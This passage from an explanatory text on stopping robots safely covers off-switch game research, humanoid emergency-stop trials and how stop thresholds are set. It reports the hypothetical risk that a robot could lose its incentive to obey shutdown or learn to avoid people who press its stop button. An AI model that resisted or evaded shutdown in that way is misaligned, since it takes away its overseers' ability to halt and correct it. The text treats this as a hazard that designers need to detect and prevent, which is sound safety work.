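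Carey (2018) raised a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showing that a robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers make mistakes in how it represents people's preferences. Carey argued for systems whose obedience requires less of the system to be correct, for instance only one small module that engineers have verified. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) questioned two other assumptions of the game, that the robot values learning what people want and that it will learn their real preferences from them.

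The model also discourages very sensitive stops, which designers want. If a stop catches every bad action but also blocks more than half of the good ones, the robot in the first example does better by ignoring it. People may gladly accept the needless stops if the robot always stops when it should.

Few robots today calculate the value of their own off switch in this way, so the game is more useful as a warning to designers than as a description of current machines. Its practical lesson is that a robot shouldn't treat a stop command as one more piece of evidence to weigh. Sangchai and colleagues' arm partly achieves this, because "STOP" bypasses the planner. Athena's wired buttons go further, because they work without any software.

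A robot that learns from rewards, and earns none while it is off, could learn to avoid people who tend to press its stop button, even if the button is wired. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, showed that some learning methods don't teach a robot to avoid interruptions, and that engineers can modify others so they don't either. Developers should therefore check that the robot hasn't learned to avoid being stopped, as well as that the button works.

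### When cutting the power is dangerous

Cutting power usually makes a wheeled robot or a bolted-down arm safer, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid that picked up one-inch cubes and carried them between two workstations. A light curtain guarded the open side of its cell.

Established methods were enough to assess most of the stopping system, including the light curtain, the emergency button and the safety controller. The last step, stopping the robot itself, was harder to assess. In a conventional Siemens design, two heavy switches cut the power, with a calculated rate of one dangerous failure in about 690 million hours. The humanoid has no such switches. Instead, a wireless message signals its balancing software to bring it to a standstill, and nobody has established how often that software fails. The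 software also runs on an onboard computer that isn't safety-rated.

Stopping a legged robot too suddenly can topple it. With both feet on the ground, the robot can slow down quickly. If the stop command arrives mid-step, it generally has to put the foot down first, so the stopping time depends on when the person presses the button. In the measurements, the mechanical part of the stop took 0.3 to 1 second. The software still has to keep the robot balanced after it has stopped.

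The researchers cut communication with the robot in four ways, three times each. It came to a stable standstill in all 12 trials, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to rule out a fall rate as high as 22 percent. The researchers haven't yet published how reliably the robot stops when someone presses the emergency button, or how far it travels before stopping at different speeds. They don't claim that the complete system meets a safety standard.

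ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop that creates no new hazards and that people can press without first considering the effects. A parent who sees a humanoid walking toward a child would have to consider whether pressing the button will make the robot fall on the child. Until engineers can show that the balancing software is dependable enough, the safer choices are to limit the walking speed, keep people farther away than the robot could fall, or use a wheeled base that stays upright without power. A robot that holds a person's weight, as MammoBot does, also needs to be able to stop without letting go.

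### Stopping on weak evidence

In the earlier example of the raised palm, ignoring a real stop signal did 100 times as much harm as a needless stop, so the robot should halt whenever the probability that the signal is real is above about 1 percent. If a sudden halt might tip a humanoid over, making the expected harm of a needless stop 20 times greater, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. Finding a gentler way to halt is usually better than ignoring more signals.

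Needless stops cause problems even when nobody gets hurt. The dancers' robot arms froze whenever their movement went beyond the manufacturer's limits, which cut improvisations short. The dancers tried wiggling the arm to feel where the limit was, but it locked without warning, so they had to move more slowly. Benford and colleagues suggest that the arm should resist more and more as it nears the limit. In a factory, people tired of needless stops might look for a way to switch off the safeguard.

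When a robot is unsure of a signal, it can slow down while it checks, rather than ignore the signal or shut down. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and needs a second to confirm a gesture will travel 1.25 metres before stopping if it keeps its speed while it checks. If it brakes to 0.25 metres per second as soon as it suspects a gesture, it stops after about 40 centimetres. If it brakes fully at the first sign, it stops after 25 centimetres.

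The earlier base-rate example had 144 false alarms a day. If each one caused a full stop that took 20 seconds to reset, the robot would lose 48 minutes a day. If the robot only slowed down for a second each time, it would lose less than two and a half minutes. The emergency button should act at the first press, without confirmation.
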